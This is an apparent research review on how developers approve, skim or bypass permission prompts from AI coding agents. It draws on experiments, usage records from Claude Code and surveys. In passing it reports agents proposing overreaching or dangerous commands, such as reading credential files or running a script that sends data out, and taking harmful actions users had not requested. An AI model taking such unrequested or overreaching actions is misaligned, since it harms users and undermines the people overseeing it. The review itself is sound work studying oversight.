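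The slow screens compare better on the formula for review time per catch than on decision time alone. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and people perform as they did here, they would spend about 10 hours reviewing for each dangerous action caught with the plainest screen, and about 12 with the best one. The best screen doubles the time spent on each request, but people catch well over 50% more dangerous actions, so the time per catch rises by only about a fifth. A system that shows few prompts can probably use the better screen. Someone who answers dozens of prompts a day is unlikely to keep spending 33 seconds on each one, and a 20-minute session with 12 requests is too short to show how long that care would last.

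False blocks would become a problem much sooner. Participants refused 8.3% of safe requests with the plainest screen and 14.2% with the best. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, people using the best screen would refuse about 142 safe requests out of every 1,000 and catch, on average, less than one dangerous one. The real number of false blocks should be lower, because people who have just seen several attacks are likely to refuse more readily than people who have seen none.

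Hossain and colleagues tested a screen they had designed, and they did not register their analysis in advance. They also showed participants only correct statements of what each action would do. In real use, software has to work out those consequences and may get them wrong, and people may trust a wrong statement as readily as a right one.

### Why the catch rates differ

A browser game is a useful comparison because its players judged shell commands. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. About a third of the commands were threats, and the average player caught about two thirds of them. The game was not a controlled experiment. Its players were whoever chose to play, and it penalized wrong answers.

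| Experiment | Share of requests that were dangerous | Dangerous requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, organised by consequence | 50% | 75.8% | 14.2% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| scalex.dev's game | About 34% | About 66% | No overall figure |

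The difficulty of the requests doesn't explain the low figure at the top. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, while many of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were designed to look harmless. In the game, players caught 88% of obviously destructive commands. Unless Anthropic's testers knew far less about shell commands than the players did, most could probably have recognised the danger if they had looked for it.

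Difficulty affected how well players did in the game. They missed 35% of commands that reached beyond the task, such as reading a file of cloud passwords. They most often missed `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. The game's history log showed that the script sent data to an outside address, but 64.7% of players approved it. Players also refused many safe commands, including 45% of requests to delete a folder of build output that the next build would recreate.

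**How often danger appeared.** The catch rates are consistent with the prevalence effect, since Anthropic's testers saw dangerous requests far less often than participants in the other studies. But the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate that effect, and none of the three experiments varied only the share of dangerous requests. Yan's came closest, using an automated reviewer that removed eight safe prompts and so raised the share of prompts involving overreach from 39% to 70%. People who saw the filtered prompts blocked no more of the overreach than people who saw every action. This is evidence against a large benefit from filtering, at least when danger is already common, but it doesn't show what happens when a filter raises the share of dangerous requests from one in 1,000 to one in 160.

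People can also miss common problems when they don't know the problems are common. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers each complete six small Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in two. Although the agent was wrong two thirds of the time, programmers fixed only 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first half of the session. These were errors in finished code, which are harder to spot than a dangerous command, and success varied from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

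The studies also differed in what people were there to do. Anthropic's testers had coding work to finish and had to answer each prompt before they could continue. Yan's participants, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers and the players of the game only had to answer requests. Research on automation complacency would predict a lower catch rate for the testers. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the extra time must have gone into the repair, but careful checking plainly takes time away from finishing the work.

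Supervising an agent can narrow a person's attention. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people who oversaw an agent operating a screen avoided a larger number of manipulative designs, but they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less outside it.

The experiments differed in how much reason they gave participants to expect a problem. Before Yan's simulated day began, participants answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own, and five of them described something the user had not asked for. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers would have met several malicious requests within the first few trials. Players of the game received a warning. Anthropic's testers had no such hint, and neither did the 303 people in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), who did ordinary tasks with compromised agents. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong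 after a general disclaimer at the start, compared with 25.0% when an alert interrupted them.

Knowing how often Anthropic's testers refused safe commands would help to show whether they were careless or reluctant to refuse. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such choices, measures the ability to tell danger from safety separately from the willingness to say no. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people who saw the plainest screen refused 45.0% of dangerous requests and 8.3% of safe ones. If Anthropic's testers were equally good at telling the two apart but needed stronger evidence before refusing, the usual form of the theory implies that they refused about 1% of safe commands. If they refused safe commands nearly as often as dangerous ones, of which they refused 13.6%, they were hardly distinguishing between them at all. More warnings might help people who see the danger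 but are reluctant to act on it, but would do little for people who don't read them.

Like Anthropic's testers, a developer using a coding agent rarely encounters danger, has other work to do, and has no reason to expect that the next command will be dangerous. The 13.6% rate is therefore a better guide to everyday coding than the rates of 45% and above. It may be too low for people protecting their own projects, because none of these experiments gave participants anything real to lose.

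Expectation is probably the easiest of the three to change, but the effect may not last. Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers how their solutions had done after the first three tasks. In the second half, the programmers fixed 18 of 35 hidden defects, up from 10 of 36, though practice may also have helped. Programmers who met a hidden defect immediately after a visible failure fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11, although those 11 tasks came from only six people. If permission prompts work the same way, a company that planted test commands to keep its developers alert would have to do it often. The programmers were usually confident even when they left a hidden defect in place, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases.

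## What usage records show about approving and skipping prompts

Records of ordinary use come from real projects, where developers have something to lose. But the records rarely show which requests were dangerous, whereas a researcher running an experiment knows which ones people should refuse. The main figures come from Anthropic, which published several of them while arguing that its automated reviewer should replace permission prompts.

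### Approval rates when danger is rare

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts. In August, it put the rate at 97% and wrote that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex. It also acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which makes the high rate much weaker evidence of reflexive approval.

If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only dangerous requests would approve 99.9% of all requests. Claude Code's users refuse about 30 in 1,000, so at least 29 of those 30 would be safe. Users presumably refuse the safe ones because the command is mistaken, unnecessary or not what they had in mind.

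The catch rate, meaning the share of dangerous requests that users refuse, cannot be higher than the refusal rate divided by the share of requests that are dangerous. With a refusal rate of 3%, users could be catching at most 30% of dangerous requests if 10% of all requests were dangerous. If 3% or fewer were dangerous, the catch rate could be anything from zero to 100%.

Probably fewer than 3% of Claude Code's prompts are for irreversible actions, though nobody has published the actual share. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude Code's prompts concentrate on riskier actions, since it does not prompt before reading a file. But even if only a third of actions led to a prompt, and these included every irreversible one, 2.4% of prompts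 would be for irreversible actions. Some of those actions would be routine, such as emailing a customer.

The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% means that the share of prompts refused fell by more than half in about five months. This could be because users paid less attention, because better models proposed fewer mistaken commands, or because the group still using manual approval changed, as some users had moved to the automated reviewer by August. Wider use of allow rules should have lowered the approval rate. Anthropic does not say how it calculated either figure, so the two may not be comparable.

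Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Anthropic found that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, where "serious" meant damage at least on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Manual approval evidently lets some real harm through. But the 6.3% covers only flagged sessions, and without a count of the dangerous actions that people refused, it can't show what share they caught. Some of the harmful actions may also have run under an allow rule, without anyone seeing a prompt.

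### Why users reject plans more often

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of permission prompts, and Anthropic cites this difference as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely. If so, the low rejection rate for prompts is weaker evidence that the requests were all acceptable.

However, users can reject a plan because it is bad, even if nothing in it is dangerous, and one poor decision among the many in a plan is enough for them to reject it. Suppose a plan contains 16 independent decisions and a developer objects to each with a probability of 3%, the same as for a single prompt. The developer would then reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, of plans, even if they paid no more attention to plans than to prompts. The number 16 was chosen to fit, but a plan could reasonably contain that many decisions.

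Developers often object to an agent's work for ordinary reasons. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to make their logs public. Claude Code users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work between two user messages. If people are dissatisfied with finished work that often, a 39% rejection rate for plans needs no special explanation.

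The contrast is evidence against the idea that developers accept whatever an agent shows them. They clearly read at least enough of a plan to find something to change. It is also convenient to object to a plan before the agent starts the work, and many users ask for one because they expect to revise it.

A better test would compare how often users refuse dangerous prompts with how often they refuse safe ones. Anthropic could use its automated reviewer to sort past prompts into these two groups, then check how users answered them. The reviewer's mistakes would make the result less reliable, but a refusal rate near 3% in both groups would be much stronger evidence of inattention than the overall approval rate.

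### Allow rules and bypass mode

Settings data avoid some of these problems, because a person who turns off a prompt has certainly stopped reading it. Anthropic published the following figures for Claude Code as of June 2026.

| Behaviour | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% | Active command-line users |
| Had a rule allowing any shell command | 5% | Unclear: all these users, or only those with a rule |
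| Had a rule allowing any program in a language such as Python | 43% | Unclear, as above |
| Had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | Users |
| Started in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions |

A Python rule written as `Bash(python:*)` approves every command that starts with "python". Python programs can delete files, send data over the internet and start other programs, so a developer who only wanted to avoid approving each test run has allowed almost anything. Anthropic says many users wrote such rules for convenience, and its automated reviewer ignores the ones it recognises.

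Anthropic's sentence can be read as giving the 5% and the 43% as shares of all active command-line users or only of those who have written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, 48% of users have a rule that permits arbitrary code, which is nearly everyone who has written a rule. If they are shares of the rule-writers, only about 24% of users have one.

Anthropic adds that "that share" was growing by about 5 percentage points every 5 weeks, but doesn't make clear whether it means all allow rules or only the broad ones. An allow rule stays in force until someone deletes it, so the share of people with at least one tends to rise as they gain experience, even if they are no more willing to write new rules than before. The growth therefore may not mean that developers were becoming less cautious.

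The 62% combines two very different choices. Clicking "don't ask again" for a test command removes a prompt that was hardly worth reading, while bypass mode removes nearly all prompts. The figure appears to include anyone who had done either even once. It may also overlap heavily with the 49.5%, so adding the two would be a mistake.

The 25% is a share of sessions, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. It also leaves out sessions that switched to bypass mode after they started. Some of the bypass sessions may have run inside containers, where bypass mode is much less risky. Anthropic publishes a container for running Claude Code unattended without approvals, but it does not say how many of the bypass sessions ran in one, so the 25% does not show how many sessions ran without protection.

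These figures show that people loosen restrictions on a large scale, but not that prompts caused the loosening, which erosion in the strict sense requires. Some developers may have wanted an unattended agent from the beginning and changed the settings on their first day. To find out whether prompts were the cause, Anthropic would need to give otherwise similar users different numbers of prompts and see who changed their settings.

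### Settings files that developers have published

Some developers upload their Claude Code settings along with their code, so outsiders can see some of the permissions they grant. The security company UpGuard (2026) announced in February that one in five developers had given coding agents unrestricted access to take high-risk actions. It had scanned 18,470 settings files from public GitHub projects, each listing the permissions granted for one project. The figure therefore measures the share of files, and a developer with several projects can appear more than once. UpGuard sells protection against this sort of exposure, so it benefits from alarming findings.

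According to BriefGlance's *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Coding Tools Unrestricted Access*, a news summary of the scan, 14.5% of the files allowed arbitrary Python code and 14.4% allowed arbitrary JavaScript code through Node.js. The two groups may overlap, so between 14.5% and 28.9% of the files allowed at least one.

The scan slightly supports the lower reading of Anthropic's figures. If nearly everyone who writes rules had a broad one, a scan of rule files would probably have found more broad rules. But the scan came four months before Anthropic's figures, when broad rules were presumably less common, and one person can have a broad rule in one project and narrow rules in four others. People who publish their private settings may also differ from those who don't. Neither the files nor Anthropic's figures show whether the agent was running in a container.

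Allow rules can also leak secrets. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes a scan of about 46,500 packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. The scan found 428 Claude Code settings files, 33 of which contained passwords or other credentials. One allow rule included a username, password and email address, probably because someone saved permission for an exact command that contained the login details. Lakera is another security company, and 33 files is a small number, but the finding shows that saving an approval to avoid future prompts can store a password in a file that later becomes public.

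### Approving automatically and interrupting more

Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than new users, and they interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic reported this in its autonomy study, which used interactive sessions from people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%.

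The most experienced people in this sample were unusually heavy users. Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day or more. These users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Each point on the curves is an average over everyone who had reached that number of sessions, so the curves do not show how much any one person changed.

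Part of the rise in interruptions probably comes from the switch to automatic approval. A user who reviews each action can redirect the agent by refusing one, but a user who approves actions automatically has to interrupt. If this were the only cause, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in automatically approved sessions and 1% in the others, assuming both kinds of session have the same number of turns. That gap looks too wide, so experienced users probably also interrupt more within at least one kind of session. They may be watching more actively or, as Anthropic suggests, giving the agent harder tasks that need more human input.

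Anthropic's main interpretation is that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The experiment with paid testers suggests that this shift gives up little protection, because people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands when prompted. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells agents that work unattended for long periods.

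There is a good case that the same figures show a loss of oversight. A person has to notice a problem before they can interrupt, and a command that deletes a database may finish before they have read it. Even at the higher interruption rate, users leave 91% of turns uninterrupted. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes experienced users as giving the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. Anthropic later wrote that supervising by interruption depends on users who are technical and attentive enough to notice when an agent goes off track, and that noticing gets harder as agents write more ambitious commands or work in groups.

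The reasons people interrupted agents support the second reading where danger is concerned. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other common reasons were that the user had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. Preventing a dangerous action is not among the five reasons Anthropic lists, although these cover only 68% of interruptions and some corrections may have prevented harm. Interrupting seems to be a reasonable way to keep an agent's work on course, but there is little sign that it replaces the check on dangerous actions that permission prompts are meant to provide.

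Interruption rates on their own are also a poor measure of how closely people are paying attention, because they can rise or fall for good reasons. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this fall as a good sign, and it may be right, since a better agent needs less correction. It also treats the higher interruption rate among experienced customers as a good sign, and that may be right too.

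Anthropic describes the gradual rise in automatic approval as trust building steadily, though it adds that some users may simply be changing a default they never wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. The difference matters for any tool that uses a person's past approvals to decide what to allow in future, because the tool would give standing permission to actions the person had approved without reading.

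SWE-chat offers a partial check from outside Anthropic. Baumann and colleagues at Stanford University found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. These rates are close to Anthropic's figure for new users. They stayed stable over time, even as sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code grew from under 20% of the total in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

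People pushed back on the agent's work about as often in sessions where it wrote virtually all the code as in other sessions, yet more security flaws got through. An automated scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in commits where the agent wrote virtually everything, compared with 0.15 where person and agent shared the writing. The two groups may have been working on different kinds of software, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to weaker supervision. It does suggest that people can correct an agent often and still miss dangers they aren't looking for.

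*AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch), a newsletter from a company that sells software analytics, reports telemetry in which 83% of the longest Claude Code turns had little human involvement, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. This is weaker evidence about supervision than it appears, because the newsletter defines a turn as ending when a person types something, so a very long turn is almost bound to have little human involvement. Some of these turns were also mostly waiting, including one that lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

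SWE-chat includes sessions from OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but its interruption figures cover only Claude Code. Without comparable approval rates for the other products, it is hard to tell how much the 97% reflects developers' general habits rather than when Claude Code prompts for approval.

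## What developers say they do with permission requests

Two teams of university researchers, neither of which sells an agent, surveyed developers about permission prompts in 2026. In both surveys, many developers said they approved actions without looking closely. Surveys can collect people's reasons and include people who use several agents. Usage records rarely show why someone pressed a button, and the most complete ones cover a single company's product.

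### Careful review of code, quick approval of actions

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They recruited through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Developers could earn $6 for a valid response.

Paid online surveys attract bots and careless answers, and the team discarded nearly two thirds of its 583 submissions. It removed 122 for faults such as missing answers, duplication or failed attention checks, including five whose respondents identified themselves as bots or language models. It then removed 251 that took less than 13 minutes, all from the social media channel, and seven more after a manual check, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

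The time limit may have excluded some honest people who answer everything quickly, including permission prompts. But it excluded nobody from Prolific, and the main results were in the same direction in both groups.

Survey respondents reported how often they approved each of seven types of agent action without close review. The table shows the share who answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type.

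| Group | Often approved at least one type without close review |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 64% (130 of 203) |
| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code | 61% (64 of 105) |
| Reviewed less of the code carefully | 67% (65 of 97) |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice | 70% (103 of 147) |
| Knew of none | 43% (20 of 46) |

The 64% includes everyone who was often lax about at least one of the seven types. The share for any single type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. If people's answers about the seven types were unrelated, more than 80% would have named at least one. The actual figure is lower because the same people tended to name several.

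Developers who reviewed code carefully were hardly more careful about the agent's actions, and chance could easily explain the difference of six percentage points. Developers can return to code after the agent has written it, but to answer a permission prompt they have to predict, in the middle of other work, the effect of an action that hasn't happened yet. That effect may never appear in the code, as when a command reads a password file.

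The main exception was people who inspected diffs, line-by-line displays of what changed in a file. They were less likely to approve four of the seven types without close review, including destructive commands and the reading of secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. But a diff would not show that an agent had read a secret, so the link may be partly due to the kind of developer who inspects diffs. Another result also calls for caution, because people who consulted documentation during code review were more likely than others to approve the reading of secrets without close review.

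Developers who knew about incidents did not report approving requests more carefully. The gap in the table remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for recruitment channel and for how often and how long people had used agents, although the group that knew of no incidents was small. Knowing about incidents is unlikely to make anyone careless. Developers who give agents more work may see more incidents, and some of the incidents the survey counted, such as passwords written into generated code, give little reason to read a prompt about a shell command. More worrying, the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types.

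Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. The link was weak to moderate and appeared in 48 of the 77 combinations of work type and action type. These developers may watch the agent and interrupt it instead, since 57% of all respondents said they monitor its output and step in when needed. Wu and colleagues leave this hypothesis for others to test.

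### Why people stop reading

Larissa Salerno and four colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, then surveyed 115 to see whether the patterns from the interviews were common. They recruited unpaid participants through professional contacts, Reddit and social media. Eight of the 115 said they had not noticed agents asking for permission and skipped the questions about prompts. Some of them may have been using bypass mode, so the results probably leave out a few of the least restricted users.

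Of the other 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. These add up to slightly more than 100%, so some people must have chosen more than one description. In response to another question, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

In interviews, developers cited delay and the number of requests as reasons for not reviewing each one carefully. One complained that approving everything by hand defeats the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and sometimes goes straight to bypassing permissions. Another often approves requests without much thought when rushing to finish. One interviewee said there was no way to go through them all. Even a developer who reads each request and decides by hand called the work exhausting.

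Familiarity has a similar effect. One developer worried about permissions at first, but said the agent kept asking for similar things and "after that, I stopped caring". This is close to what habituation theory predicts. Three interviewees also pay less attention when the agent runs in a sandbox or another controlled environment.

Skimming permission requests because of trust in a sandbox differs from skimming them out of fatigue. A developer who skims because the agent can reach only disposable files is being reasonable, provided the sandbox blocks everything else. But the two reasons are hard to separate within one person. The interviewee who thought there were too many requests was also the one who had stopped caring, and was one of the three who relied on a controlled environment.

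Nobody is reported as saying that they miss dangerous requests because such requests are rare. This is weak evidence against the prevalence effect, because people probably wouldn't notice it in themselves. Complacency is easier to recognise. In the survey, 31.8% said they oversee an agent less closely once it has proved reliable.

### Where developers say they draw a line

Many respondents said they check some requests more carefully than others. 76.6% said they do so when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and 63.6% when a request is unexpected. Some (22.4%) refuse to give blanket permission and prefer to be asked every time. One interviewee had grown more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, the opposite of the pattern in Wu and colleagues' survey.

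In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, most respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%), email and other personal information (58.9%), or administrator ("root" or "sudo") commands (56.1%). Only 23.4% ruled out deletion altogether, though 69.2% were less willing to allow it than other actions. One interviewee asks the agent to explain any deletion request they doubt, then prefers to delete the files by hand.

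A limit that a developer has in mind but hasn't set in the tool protects them only if a prompt appears and they read it. Claude Code doesn't ask before reading a file, so a developer who would never grant access to sensitive data may not get the chance to refuse. Developers who check deletions more carefully also have to notice that a request is a deletion. Skimming might be enough to notice this, since 31.8% said they look at the file a request names and 25.2% at the command or title.

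Developers in other surveys also say they want to stay in charge. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals for *Agents on a leash* (2026). In the survey, 60% said they block agents from making unapproved system changes, and 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Yet a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, according to Anthropic's records. Both can be true, because a few heavy users may account for many of those sessions. It is also unclear whether the 63% includes the 41% of respondents who did not use agents at work.

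Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and did not want AI involved. Three language models sorted the 1,535 written responses by the most autonomy the developer would accept, and human checks of a sample agreed closely with the models' sorting. In 74% of responses, the developer wanted to approve anything the AI produced before it took effect. Two of the five authors work at Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in wider use of coding agents, so company bias is unlikely to explain this reluctance. But the developers were mostly describing approval of finished work, such as code, tests and documents. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that people who insist on approving finished work may still be lax about what an agent does along the way.

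The same two surveys suggest that developers may not closely match their caution to the work. In Wu and colleagues' data, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities, such as testing or planning, explained 2.1%. Choudhuri and colleagues stress that task type mattered, and developers did accept much less autonomy in design and mentoring than in coding. But all the factors they measured, including task type, explained only 7% of the variation, and allowing for stable differences between individuals raised that to 49%. Habit and temperament may therefore influence how much autonomy developers give an agent more than the type of work does. The type of activity is only a rough guide to danger, though, since testing can involve both harmless and destructive commands.

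### How far to believe the answers

People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, and questionnaires can't measure attention. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, about 75 of the 107 respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 51 said they read requests carefully. At least 24 people therefore claimed close attention but not careful reading. They may have meant that they think about permissions in general, or that they read only the requests that look risky.

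The experiments suggest a larger gap. If the respondents' answers also described Anthropic's testers, 47.7% of the testers would have read each request carefully. Even if nobody else had refused the dangerous command, those careful readers would have had to approve it more than 70% of the time to produce the observed catch rate of 13.6%. That would be surprising, because the commands were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them. Some of the difference may come from the setting, since the testers were not protecting their own projects. The rest is probably exaggeration about how often or how carefully people read prompts.

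In Yan's experiment, people often approved actions similar to ones they had earlier said an assistant should never take. A far smaller share of them set a "never" rule for private information than the 61.7% of survey respondents who said they would never give an agent sensitive data. However, Yan's participants were not developers, and "private information" in the experiment meant bank records and personal messages rather than a company's passwords. Still, a person's firm answer on a questionnaire seems to be a poor guide to what they will allow when a prompt appears.

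If people exaggerate their care, the share who often approve without close review is probably higher than 64%. Wu and colleagues treat this as a habit rather than a mistake, because a quick approval can be sensible when an action is familiar or low-risk. They did not ask about allow rules, which can approve routine commands automatically. Some developers with such rules may give more thought to the fewer prompts they still see, while others may count every automatic approval as one made without review.

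Neither survey can establish why people behave as they do. Wu and colleagues questioned each person once, so they can't tell whether loose approval habits began before or after people learned of incidents. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful. They were comparing themselves with their earlier behaviour, whereas the early and late catch rates in Anthropic's experiment came from different testers. Their answers support the idea that attention erodes, but they rely on memory, and people could also become less careful because the agent has improved and they trust it more. Wu and colleagues hypothesise that people review less closely as requests build up in a session, but they list this as still to be tested.

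The percentages don't describe developers in general either, because both surveys relied on volunteers who already used agents. People with strong feelings about permissions may also have been more likely to respond. Most respondents in Wu and colleagues' survey lived in the United States, while over half of those in Salerno and colleagues' survey were from Sweden or Brazil.

### What would make developers grant more autonomy

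Wu and colleagues asked people what would make them willing to give their agents more autonomy and, in a separate question, what one thing they would fix or add. The researchers sorted the written answers into four categories, and one answer could fall into several.

| What developers wanted | Examples | To grant more autonomy (175 answers) | One thing to fix or add (97 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
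| Reliable | Gets the work right and checks it | 66% | 60% |
| Observable | Shows what it does and why, and asks instead of guessing | 35% | 13% |
| Bounded | Stays within permissions and protects sensitive data | 34% | 11% |
| Reversible | Limits or undoes the damage from mistakes | 19% | 8% |

At least one of the last three came up in 59% of the answers about autonomy. The second question asked for a single change, which partly explains its lower figures. But reliability came up about as often in answers to both questions, even among the 90 people who answered both. Those 90 people mentioned bounds and observability at least twice as often when asked about autonomy. Developers seem to want a reliable agent either way, and to care more about bounds and observability when they consider letting it work unsupervised.

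*To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a survey of 860 Microsoft developers by some of the same researchers as *You Shall Not Pass!*, found similar demands. Developers wanted AI systems to have explicit limits on their authority and only the access they need, to show where their output came from, and to signal when they are uncertain.

Some developers want to set limits on agents without having to answer more prompts. One of Wu and colleagues' respondents wanted to "decide exactly what the agent can access, modify, delete, or deploy" without supervising every action. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, more detailed controls over permissions or resources appealed to 56.1% of respondents, and one respondent wanted to confine agents to chosen folders and tools to avoid having to pay constant attention.

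In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted agents to stop and ask before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted this when instructions were ambiguous. The most common reason for stepping in, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Permission prompts cover individual commands, so they may interrupt developers often without addressing the problem that concerns them most.

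Refusing a command can also leave the agent's limits unclear. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach, such as anything that requires a password.

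Observability may be harder to provide than it sounds, because people have to look at what they are shown. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity, but 42.1% said they sometimes skip or cut short reading an agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% logged or audited agent actions. A record could still help someone find out later what went wrong, even if nobody reads it while the agent works.

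The conditions developers name for giving agents autonomy also don't match how much they already give. Wu and colleagues compared how much autonomy developers gave agents in each kind of work with which safeguards they used, and found no reliable link in any of 110 comparisons. If safeguards made developers comfortable, those who restricted an agent's access or required approval for risky actions should have given it more freedom elsewhere. A survey of 203 people could miss a weak link, and existing safeguards may not be good enough for developers to trust them much. But developers may also decide how much freedom to give an agent mainly by habit and convenience, and think about conditions only when someone asks.

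## Measured effects on time, output and task success

Developers complain that permission prompts slow them down. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that among its business customers, people who use auto mode "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, which are proposed code changes that developers submit for colleagues to review).

### What the 25% figure can support

Anthropic published the figure in the article announcing auto mode as the new default, but does not say how it made the comparison. It may have compared the output of people who use auto mode with that of people who don't, or with their own earlier output.

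If the comparison was between different people, self-selection could explain the whole gap. Before the default changed, auto mode ran only for people or companies that had chosen it, and people who choose a mode made for long unattended work probably give agents more work anyway. Suppose heavy users open ten pull requests a week and light users open four, whatever mode they use. If heavy users made up 60% of the people in auto mode and 35% of everyone else, the auto mode group would open about 25% more pull requests per person even though the mode had no effect. Comparing the same people before and after they switched would avoid this problem, but a better model or a busier project could raise their output at the same time.

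Pull requests are also a loose measure of output. A developer can submit the same work as one large change or five small ones, and an agent that runs unattended may tend to submit small ones. Each pull request also takes a colleague time to review. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so part of a 25% increase in pull requests could simply lengthen the review queue.

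The time that prompts take offers a check on the claimed 25% gain. If output rises in proportion to working time, a 25% gain means that prompts had been taking up a fifth of the week, or 8 hours out of 40. The median decision time on the plainest screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment was 16.3 seconds. At that rate, a developer would have to answer about 1,770 prompts a week, or over 350 per working day, to fill 8 hours. Anthropic speaks of "dozens or hundreds". At 100 a day, answering takes about 2.3 hours a week. Prompts could then explain the full 25% only if each one took almost a minute, including the agent's waiting and the developer's return to other work.

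### Waiting, and returning to other work

A permission prompt could take a minute in total, because people often look away while an agent runs. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) logged what people did while they waited for an agent. The median wait was 76 seconds, and participants spent 35% of the waiting time away from the agent's tab. If a permission prompt appeared at a random moment in such a wait, the person would be away from the tab about one time in three.

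Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day, is doing something else when 35 of them appear, and needs two minutes after each of those 35 to get back to that work. That adds almost 6 hours a week to the 2.3 hours spent answering, for a total of about 8. The two minutes are an assumption, and the participants were waiting for an agent to finish, not to ask permission. The calculation shows only that the 25% figure is not absurd and that most of the lost time could come from resuming other work.

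When the researchers added a side chat where participants could continue with the task, time away from the agent's tab fell to 13%, though the waits were about as long as before. A person who stays with the task has less context to recover when a prompt appears.

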